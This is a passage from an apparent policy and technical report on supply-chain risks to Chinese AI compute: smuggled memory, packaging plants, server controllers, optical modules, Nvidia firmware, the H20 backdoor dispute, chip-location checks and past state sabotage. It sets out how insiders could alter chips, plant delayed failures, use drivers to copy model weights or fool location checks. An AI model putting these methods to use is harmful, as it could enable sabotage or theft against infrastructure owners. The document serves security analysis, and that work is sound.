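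The grey market would be an excellent way for a government with such help to deliver the stacks. Ordinary customers can buy from the makers, so a buyer who pays several times the normal price for smuggled HBM is very likely to be building Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 80% of smuggled HBM. The attacker could send altered stacks to China without putting any in Western data centres, and a buyer with a strange batch could hardly ask the manufacturer about it. Huawei therefore has more reason to distrust any given smuggled stack than one from its other sources. Smuggling is probably also the smallest source, since even by Epoch AI's estimate, only about one in twenty of the Ascends made in 2026 contains smuggled memory.

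A foreign government would need to recruit an insider or break in to alter Chinese stacks, as it would at SMIC. CXMT has many possible recruits. Patel and colleagues write that it hired engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and learned parts of the process from American and Japanese equipment makers. The stacking may also involve more companies than in Korea, because Chinese packaging firms are preparing to stack CXMT's dies. An insider could learn far more about the target than Samsung's staff could, especially if the memory is a custom design that only Huawei uses.

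Huawei presumably knows who makes its memory and can send its own engineers to the factory, but its customers can't do either. DeepSeek may not learn whether the memory in its 950DTs came from a Chinese factory or a smuggler unless it opens some of the chips.

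## Packaging, server boards and optical links

Packaging plants combine processor dies and memory stacks from different countries. The packager chooses which dies go into each chip, makes some of the wiring between them, and often runs the final test, but it cannot redesign the circuits inside a die.

### How a packager builds a chip

Huawei hasn't published its process for packaging Ascend chips. SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a leading Chinese packager, describes the techniques such chips generally need. Customers send the company finished wafers and pay it for the following work.

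1. Machines plate tiny metal bumps onto each die to carry its power and signals. SJ Semiconductor can place them 20 micrometres apart and fit several hundred thousand on one die.
2. Needles touch the dies while they are still on the wafer, and a tester checks their voltage, current, timing and function. The plant then thins the wafer, cuts it up and keeps the dies that passed.
3. The plant prepares the interposer, the thin piece of silicon whose copper wiring will connect the dies. SJ Semiconductor can make one about three times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once, or roughly 2,500 square millimetres.
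4. Machines mount the processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer, and the interposer on a substrate. The substrate is a small, stiff circuit board that spreads the connections out so that they can meet the much coarser wiring of a server board.
5. A tester powers up the finished package and runs programs on it. SJ Semiconductor is developing test equipment for packages that draw up to 1,200 watts.

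SJ Semiconductor offers all of these steps as one service and also writes test programs for customers, so a group of insiders there could alter a chip and then pass it in testing. Huawei can reduce this risk by retesting a random sample of chips with its own programs and equipment.

### What a packager could add or swap

A packager could replace a processor die with a doctored copy, but someone else would have to make the copy. The copy would have to work as an Ascend and have the same bumps in the same places, so the attacker would need Huawei's design, a foundry, and a set of masks costing millions of dollars. The packager would then put the copies into perhaps a few hundred chips. Swapping a memory stack is easier because many stacks are standard products.

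The interposer is the part a packager can most easily change without outside help. Everything that passes between the processor and its HBM crosses the interposer, and the packager may make it in its own plant. But an ordinary interposer has only wires, and copying or changing data selectively takes transistors. A packager who altered the wiring could therefore do just a few useful things. It could make a power line too thin, so that it burns out after a year or two. It could also connect the processor's factory test port to an outside contact, for use by someone who can reach the server board.

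Some newer packages have transistors in the lower layer, where a hidden circuit would be much harder to notice than among plain copper wires. SJ Semiconductor reports that it is already mass-producing chips that sit on this kind of lower layer, called active silicon. Epoch AI doesn't expect Ascend chips to have stacked processor dies until 2030.

X-ray inspection is good at finding crude changes. Metal blocks X-rays and silicon lets most of them through, so an image shows the bumps, the larger copper wires, and any extra die that has metal contacts. A substituted die with the right bumps would look normal. Infrared light passes through silicon and can show more of a die's structure, but not individual 7 nm-class transistors. Inspectors also have to limit the X-ray dose. SJ Semiconductor advertises a lower-radiation method of checking bumps on advanced chips, to avoid affecting the chips.

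Electrical tests are better at finding a circuit inserted between the processor and its memory. In the 910C, about 400 gigabytes a second pass through each memory stack's 1,024 data connections. Each connection therefore carries about 3.1 billion bits a second, and each bit lasts about a third of a nanosecond. A circuit that intercepted and resent the data would add a noticeable delay, unless it was very fast or the processor adjusted for it automatically. One that only copied the data would disturb the signal much less. Huawei could look for either kind of circuit by comparing suspect chips with thousands of others of the same model.

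Deliberately weak joints would probably be the hardest change to prove. A slightly wrong temperature or badly cured glue can leave joints that pass the final test but crack after months of heating and cooling. Packaging already fails often enough to make this look like an accident. If one Ascend package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes, making 1.5 million working chips in 2026 would produce about 375,000 failed packages. Many of those would contain good dies and memory. Unless Huawei keeps its own count of the rejects, an insider could take some and use their genuine parts to build doctored packages.

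### Who packages Chinese AI chips

High-end packaging in China is very concentrated. Brokerage analysts estimate that SJ Semiconductor had 85% of the Chinese market in 2024 for 2.5D packaging, in which dies sit side by side on an interposer. For packaging as a whole, Gartner ranked the company only fourth in China and tenth in the world that year, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026).

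SJ Semiconductor depends just as heavily on one buyer. Its listing document, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), shows that its largest customer provided 41% of sales in 2022, 69% in 2023 and 74% in the first half of 2025. The document doesn't name the customer, but Huawei is the obvious candidate because it designs both phone processors and AI chips, and its phones returned to Chinese-made advanced processors in 2023.

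The accounts also show that this customer buys a lot of the packaging that AI chips need. The Star reports that packages combining several dies made up just over 56% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue by mid-2025, up from 5% in 2022. Even if the largest customer had bought everything else the company sold, about 44% of revenue, it would still have had to buy more than half of the multi-die packaging to account for 74% of revenue.

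However, SJ Semiconductor may not be packaging most of Huawei's new chips. According to IDC, Huawei's card shipments nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but SJ Semiconductor reports that its revenue from multi-die packaging rose by only 2.6% over the same period. Timing or lower prices could explain part of the gap. The 950PR may also need a simpler package, since its memory is probably not HBM. If these factors don't explain the gap, other plants are doing much of the additional work, and Huawei has to trust them too.

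Three other large Chinese packagers, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, could be among them. SJ Semiconductor names all three as competitors moving into multi-die packaging. Patel and colleagues found that JCET and Tongfu were also building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies, so one company might both assemble a memory stack and mount it beside the processor. They also say Huawei aims to own its packaging, along with its processor and memory production, but they don't name a Huawei packaging plant.

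No single shareholder controls SJ Semiconductor. SMIC and JCET set it up in 2014, and China's state semiconductor fund later backed it. SMIC sold its stake for about $400 million in 2021, which The Star says many saw as an attempt to shield the company from American restrictions. The United States had already put SJ Semiconductor on its trade blacklist in December 2020. When the company listed, its largest shareholder was an investment fund from the city of Wuxi, with 10.89%. The five largest shareholders or groups together held 39%, and each had one seat on the board.

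The company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but only 0.02% of its assets are outside China. A foreign government would therefore have little legal power over it and would have to recruit from its roughly 6,700 employees or break into its network. In May and June 2026 the company began building two plants, in Jiangyin and Shanghai, at a planned cost of almost 20 billion yuan. Huawei will have more staff and equipment to vet when the plants open.

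Foreign customers give outsiders another way in, because big chip buyers send engineers to inspect their suppliers' production lines. SJ Semiconductor says it serves leading customers at home and abroad, and its first customer was the American chip designer Qualcomm. Its foreign business must now be fairly small if Huawei is its largest customer. The other three packagers have stronger foreign connections. The state-owned group China Resources controls JCET, which has plants in Singapore and South Korea. Tongfu packages chips for AMD at plants the two companies own jointly, and Huatian owns a packaging company in Malaysia. These connections give foreign companies and governments more contact with the packagers' staff, though they don't suggest disloyalty to Chinese customers.

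### Imported tools and materials

Chinese packagers still use a lot of foreign equipment. Epoch AI lists the main tools for hybrid bonding, the solderless method that Huawei plans to use to stack Ascend dies in 2030. Manufacturers already need several of these tools to make interposers and memory stacks.

| Step | Main makers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | On Lam's tools only |
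| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Limited |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic (Japan) and others | No |
| Holding and aligning thin wafers | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group (Austria) and others | No |
| Bonding one wafer to another | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (US) | No |
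| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

The last column covers controls on types of tool. Some controls also target particular buyers, so an American supplier may need a licence to sell SJ Semiconductor a machine that other Chinese companies can buy freely. European and Japanese toolmakers face fewer restrictions. Chinese buyers' share of Besi's sales rose from roughly 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, although Epoch AI considers this a noisy signal.

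Restrictions on a tool don't always stop the work it is used for. Patel and colleagues report that China cannot freely buy the bonding machines that Hanmi, a South Korean company, makes for recent HBM, but that older machines can do the job more slowly at little extra cost.

Chinese companies are developing substitutes. The equipment maker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Huawei has its own toolmaker, SiCarrier. SJ Semiconductor has reached trial production with Chinese machines for grinding and cutting dies, and is testing domestic materials for its interposer packages. It also reports that the main materials for multi-die packaging are in short supply. One of these is an insulating film that every maker of high-end substrates needs and that comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

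A toolmaker would find it much harder to plant a hidden circuit than a foundry, which has the layout, or a packager, which has the parts. A bonding machine only places the dies that its operators load, so even malicious software could not make it add an extra one. The software could make the machine press some joints too lightly or stop working after a certain date. An inspection machine could collect images of the dies or, like SMIC's metrology tools, help hide someone else's change. Materials makers would find it even harder to add a circuit, since a film or glue contains no electronics, but they can cut off the supply or deliver a bad batch.

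A substrate supplier has more scope to tamper because it makes the wiring. It could reroute a connection or embed a small chip between the substrate's layers. The chip's metal contacts would show up in an X-ray, so Huawei could check substrates fairly cheaply before using them.

### The server board

Each server in a CloudMatrix 384 holds eight Ascends, along with general-purpose processors that TSMC may have made. The board also has power regulators, clocks, storage and network chips from many suppliers. Most of these parts would be of little use for stealing a model. A power regulator, for instance, never handles data, but one with a hidden timer could shut down the board.

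The main exception is the *management controller*, a small computer on the board with its own processor, software and network connection. It keeps running when the rest of the server is off. Technicians use it to remotely restart a server, change its settings, install firmware or load a different operating system, and an attacker who controlled it could do the same. The controller doesn't normally have access to the model's weights, but an attacker could use it to start the server with software that copies them.

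Huawei designs the controller chip for its own servers and writes the firmware. Its customers therefore depend on Huawei for the controller as well as the Ascend chip, and on the foundry that made the controller. Many other Chinese server makers, including some that build machines for Nvidia chips, buy controllers from the Taiwanese company ASPEED and base their firmware on code from American Megatrends, a US company. Huawei also sells Ascend boards to partners that build servers under their own names. A partner can change the parts around the board, and can load altered firmware unless the board accepts only firmware signed by Huawei.

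A cluster owner can limit what a compromised controller does by putting all the controllers on a separate network with no route to the internet. This would block remote commands and make it much harder to send data out. It would not stop a controller that acts on a timer, and technicians would still have to bring in firmware updates from the vendor.

### Optical links

A CloudMatrix needs far more optical equipment than Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the NVL72, because it spreads its processors over 16 racks. The NVL72 fits in one rack and links its processors with copper. The CloudMatrix uses optical modules, which are plugs that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie counted 6,912 of them in one CloudMatrix, or 18 for each processor. Epoch AI's figures for the links support a total of about this size. At 400 gigabytes a second, each processor would need eight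 modules that each carry 400 gigabits a second. Every link needs a module at both ends, so 384 processors would need 6,144. The machine also has a separate network for traffic to other machines, which could account for the rest.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei's next system, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 processors, also with optical links. Large optical networks have more routine failures than a single rack, and those failures could hide a few sabotaged modules.

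Huawei has not said who makes the CloudMatrix modules. It has its own optical-components business, and several of the world's largest module makers are Chinese companies that also supply American data centres. The most advanced parts inside a module are more likely to be foreign. American and Japanese companies lead in making the fastest lasers, and two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, make most of the signal-processing chips that clean up the data in a conventional module.

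A security team would worry most about that signal processor, since it handles every bit that passes through. The CloudMatrix largely avoids the problem. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, it uses a simpler type of module with no signal processor, and the chips at either end of the link clean up the signal instead. The lasers may still be foreign, but a laser only turns a signal into light and cannot pick out a model's weights.

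The small control chip in each optical module monitors the module's temperature and power. If tampered with, this chip could switch off the laser and interrupt a training run, but it would have no obvious way to copy the data. Technicians can replace a suspect module with one from another supplier in minutes. The chips in the switches that the modules plug into are a bigger concern because they read and direct the traffic, and TSMC may have made those too.

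## Nvidia chips in Chinese clusters

Nvidia supplied about half of the computing power in China, and its chips give an American company more direct control than any other chips in Chinese clusters do. A foundry or memory maker handles a part once, before it ships, whereas Nvidia designs the processor, signs its firmware and issues its drivers (the software that lets a server's operating system use the chip). Owners must keep installing Nvidia's code to get bug fixes or new features. The US government can also pressure Nvidia more easily than it can pressure TSMC or Samsung, because Nvidia is based in the United States.

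### What signed firmware permits and prevents

An Nvidia data-centre chip contains small control processors for tasks such as starting the chip and regulating its power. Some of their firmware is stored on the board, and the driver loads the rest when the machine starts.

Nvidia calculates a short digital fingerprint of each firmware file and signs it with a private key. The chip has a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before running the firmware, the chip recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails and the chip doesn't run the file.

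The firmware check protects the owner from smugglers, warehouse workers and repair technicians, who can't install their own firmware unless they find a flaw in the check. It also stops a Chinese laboratory that distrusts Nvidia's firmware from replacing it with its own version. The laboratory can't easily inspect the firmware either, because Nvidia publishes source code for part of its Linux driver but not for the firmware.

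A signature shows who approved the code but doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Nvidia could sign a malicious update, and so could an employee who misused the signing system or a thief who stole the key. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole and published two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and other criminals used them to make malware look genuine. Nvidia's chips don't rely on those certificates, but the theft shows that a large chip company can lose control of a signing key.

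US courts have not settled whether the government could force Nvidia to sign an update. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock an iPhone. Apple fought it, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on the order.

A malicious driver would probably be more useful to a thief than an altered chip. Part of the driver runs with the operating system's highest privileges, so it could read a model's weights from memory and send them out through the server's network connection. Malicious firmware would be better suited to sabotage. It could slow the chip down, change its voltage enough to cause errors, or stop it from starting.

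Software can also be targeted more precisely than a change to the silicon. Each chip has a serial number, so Nvidia could send the same update worldwide and have it harm only particular chips. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, so the model number alone indicates that a chip is probably in China. Smuggled chips are harder to target because Nvidia's sales records identify the original buyer rather than the current owner.

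### Refusing updates and isolating machines

Data-centre operators normally download Nvidia's updates and decide when to install them. An operator who stops installing them avoids any tampering with later versions by Nvidia or anyone with its signing key. Stopping updates doesn't remove any tampering already in the chip or its current firmware.

The drawbacks of refusing updates grow over time. Nvidia publishes notices about security flaws in its drivers, and attackers can use these notices to target machines that still run the old versions. An operator who refuses every update for fear of Nvidia may therefore end up more exposed to ordinary hackers. New AI software also tends to need recent drivers.

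A more practical policy is to wait a few months, compare the file with a copy downloaded in another country, and test it on a few servers. The comparison would expose a version made for China, but not a single worldwide version that checked serial numbers before acting.

Isolating the machines from the internet protects them better, but it suits training more than public services, which have to receive questions and return answers. An operator can put separate computers between the public and the Nvidia servers and let only text through, but that still leaves a narrow route for a trigger. Isolation also slows maintenance, because staff have to carry software in and outside engineers can't diagnose faults remotely.

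Isolating a cluster from outside networks would not protect it from a shutdown timer. If a chip needed fresh permission every month to keep working, cutting the connection would itself cause the shutdown. Nobody has shown that the H20 contains such a function, but similar fears led China's internet regulator to demand an explanation from Nvidia in 2025.

### The H20 dispute

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

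Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, then told Reuters he was planning a bill, which would have led to rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

The Chip Security Act followed in May. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Senate version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Foster and seven other members introduced a House version on 15 May. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described a requirement that chipmakers add location-verification technology to chips before export, but did not mention blocking chips from starting up.

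By July Washington had decided to let H20 sales resume, but Chinese officials were growing more suspicious. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors that manufacturers could control with special signals. It suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese chips and operating systems. A few days later the White House published an AI plan that called for exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips.

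On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and told it to submit supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the announcement. The regulator gave these grounds:

- Nvidia's computing chips had recently been "exposed" as having serious security problems.
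- American lawmakers had called for advanced exported chips to have tracking and location functions.
- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

None of these grounds includes a technical finding about the H20. The regulator did not describe the security problems, name the experts or say that anyone had tested a chip. The lawmakers' call was about future exports.

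Foster's interview lends some support to the claim about tracking, but the one about remote shutdown is harder to support. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from an American policy institute, mentions that regulators might one day lock or slow chips remotely, but says this would first require new control mechanisms on the chips.

Nvidia denied the accusation that evening. A spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. In August the company also denied that its chips had kill switches, functions that let someone disable a chip remotely. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia argued that chips should not have kill switches because they would give hackers a way in.

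A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at only 500,000 yuan. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. The regulator opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed its products less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

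Sixteen months after the summons, neither the regulator nor an independent laboratory appears to have published evidence of a backdoor or kill switch in the H20. This is some evidence that the chip has neither, because Chinese companies own more than a million H20s and Chinese researchers have strong reasons to publicise a discovery. But a dormant function could be very hard to find, and the authorities might keep a discovery secret.

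### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The bill's best-known form of location verification relies on the speed of light. A *landmark server*, whose position the checker knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The server measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second), and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

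Suppose a cloud company says a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be no more than 300,000 × 0.005 / 2 = 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least about 17 milliseconds. Real replies take longer because light travels through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of its full speed.

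Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. A smuggler could put a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, but the computer wouldn't have the chip's secret key, so it would have to forward the random number to China and wait for the signature. To make the chip seem closer, the smuggler would need to extract the key or exploit the time that the server allows for signing. If the server subtracted 2 milliseconds for signing and the smuggler could sign instantly, the chip could appear up to 300 kilometres closer.

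Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not to tell apart two nearby sites on opposite sides of the Chinese border.

A chip that doesn't reply at all is more of a problem, because it might be in China but might also be broken, in storage or in a cluster that its owner has isolated for good reasons. In *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET recommends following up suspicious results with physical inspections. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that an independent organisation run the servers, which would keep a chip seller from judging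 its own customers.

### Whether location checks weaken security

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that it would not let anyone disable a chip. CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, says the bill requires neither a kill switch nor spyware. It adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, and that a location check would need little technical change because chips already report their temperature and power use. Dorsey (2026) makes a similar case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

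The drafting history gives China some reason for doubt. A July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows changes to the original bill, which apparently told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The redraft seems to delete that instruction. It also adds a clause saying that nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch, a restriction on where a chip can operate, or a location function built into the hardware.

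The clause in the draft states only that the act does not direct the department to require a kill switch. It does not forbid one, although CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* interprets the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process.

Nvidia also objects more broadly that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". This is persuasive against a hidden shutdown function, since anyone who stole the right key could shut down every chip that had it. It is less persuasive against a location check that the owner knows about and that only signs a random number. Such a check still adds code and a regular connection to an outside server, either of which might contain a flaw. Even the bill's July draft calls for an analysis of whether new security mechanisms could introduce vulnerabilities.

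In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether the checks would work, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

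Nvidia's later actions support Foster. On 30 November it said it would require *neoclouds* (companies that buy AI chips and rent them out) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

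Even without a built-in kill switch, a signed update could disable a chip that accepts new firmware from Nvidia by preventing it from starting. The bill would not create that power, but if it led to regular online checks, it would discourage Chinese owners from isolating their machines, which is one of their best defences against remote commands.

### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, probably by a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, and the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* both give that count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which nobody counts individual votes. Committees often hold a voice vote before a recorded one, which could explain the difference.

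The bill is not yet law. Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also reports his endorsement. The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so its details could still change.

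The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. If the defence bill became law in December 2026, the deadline would fall in December 2027. The department could accept periodic inspections instead of timed replies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. She also objects that the inspections need not be random, which would give a smuggler time to prepare.

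The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad. It would do little about the Nvidia chips already installed in China, and most smugglers would presumably ignore or try to defeat it. It would mainly affect chips in places such as Malaysia, before anyone diverts them to China.

### Licensed sales

A legally bought Nvidia chip normally passes from Nvidia's contractors to a server maker and then to the customer, sometimes through a distributor. The buyer can ask for support and compare delivery records. Everyone in the chain knows the hardware is going to China.

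In January 2026, new US rules allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Newsday reported that the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the H200s had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

This detour added an opportunity for tampering, because American customs officers, carriers and warehouse staff could physically access hardware whose paperwork named a Chinese customer. A customs stop is not evidence that anyone altered the chips, but a security team in Beijing would have good reason to inspect them on arrival.

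Few H200s seem to have arrived by this route. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but that hardly any chips had arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later described how the head of the US export-control agency had pressed staff to approve sales faster. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Bloomberg, in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

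The H20s that Chinese companies already own therefore matter much more than the H200s. Without new sales, Nvidia's influence in China will shrink as owners retire old chips, but Nvidia can still issue updates for those that remain.

### Smuggling through third countries

Smuggled chips usually ship from the factory to a buyer who appears to be allowed to own them. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or reached unauthorised users by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total is more than twice as high because much smuggling goes unnoticed.

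C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and examined who owns a large chip importer already under American scrutiny. In March 2026, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

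A smuggled server may pass through a server maker, a reseller, a company that poses as the final customer, several freight firms and a warehouse where workers repack it. Any of them could open the case, although Nvidia's signatures would still prevent them from loading their own firmware onto the main chip. They could more easily tamper with the server's management controller, storage or network card. The final buyer can't safely ask Nvidia whether the server left the factory in the condition in which it arrived.

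Smuggling can hide the chips' final owner from Nvidia, much as buying through an intermediary may have hidden Huawei from TSMC. The owner stays hidden only until investigators discover the smuggling route. American investigators have reportedly let some shipments continue so they could find out where the chips were going.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reproduces much of the report. Five people in the server supply chain said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. Other unnamed sources said the trackers could help build cases against smugglers, and that investigators had used similar devices for decades, for example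 to follow aircraft parts.

SiliconANGLE's account of the report, *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), describes some trackers inside the servers. Heise online's account, *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*, suggests that China's suspicions may have had some basis.

The trackers don't support the accusation about the H20. The Chinese regulator was concerned about functions in Nvidia's chip, while the reports describe separate devices that investigators added to shipments. A tracker needs no connection to the processor and does not change its calculations. Under the definition used here, it is a hardware compromise only if someone alters a chip, a board or firmware to install it.

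However, the operation required much of what an attacker would need to tamper with a server in transit. The authorities had to identify a suspicious shipment, get access to it, hide an object in it and send it on without alarming the recipient. An intelligence agency with the same access could replace a network card instead. After smuggled memory, smuggled Nvidia servers are probably the most inviting target in the Chinese fleet for this kind of attack, and each one is a complete computer in which to hide something.

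### Chips rented abroad

Renting avoids bringing chips into China, but the customer never controls the hardware. The cloud company installs the firmware and drivers, the data-centre owner controls the building, and the staff of both can open the servers. The Chinese customer has to send its data and often its model weights to those machines. It can encrypt them in transit but usually has to decrypt them there to use them.

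The US government is restricting this route as well. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centres abroad now need a licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. The usual American formula for processing performance multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the length of each number in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 points by this formula, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

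Nvidia has added its own conditions. It reportedly wants foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). It also asks neoclouds for customer lists before it allocates chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

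These measures make it harder for Chinese companies to rent anonymously. With a customer list, Nvidia knows who uses the machines, and Fleet Intelligence can show where the chips are and whether they are working properly. Together, the two would help someone choose which servers to target, though neither gives Nvidia the model's weights.

### China's limits on buying Nvidia chips

Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips too. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres receiving any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would consider projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether officials have changed the guidance since.

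Private companies have had more freedom. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, under import licences that officials grant case by case. The US had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia decided in November to stop selling H200s to China, which has made the import licences much less useful.

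Beijing has let two of the country's largest technology companies import more Nvidia chips, which suggests it isn't certain that the chips contain an active backdoor. The policy is consistent with a more moderate concern about security and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. Keeping the chips abroad does more to help Chinese chipmakers than to improve security, because a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia runs the same Nvidia firmware as one in China, and ByteDance also has to trust the data center's operators.

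## When states have sabotaged or intercepted hardware

Chinese companies buy some of their AI hardware through smugglers and other middlemen. Governments have sabotaged goods that other secretive buyers ordered, and those cases help show whether buying through middlemen makes a company more likely to receive altered hardware. None of the known cases involves an AI accelerator, and some are much better documented than others.

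### Faulty goods for the Soviet Union

In 1974 President Nixon barred the sale of powerful American computers to the Soviet Union. A branch of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was already stealing and covertly buying Western technology. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer spying for France, handed over about 4,000 documents on this work. France shared them with the CIA, which could then see what the KGB still wanted.

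*The Farewell Dossier*, an article by Weiss on the CIA's website, describes how he and his colleagues in the Reagan administration used the list. In January 1982 he proposed supplying the KGB with products that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. He thought the plan would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had collected. American companies helped prepare the goods, and the CIA slipped them into the KGB's buying channels. Weiss writes that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

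The CIA knew who the customer was, though probably not which weapon or factory would receive each item. Weiss proposed the plan, so he is a good witness to it, but his evidence about the results is weaker. He doesn't explain what was wrong with the chips, who made them or whether any failed, and he had an interest in presenting the operation as a success.

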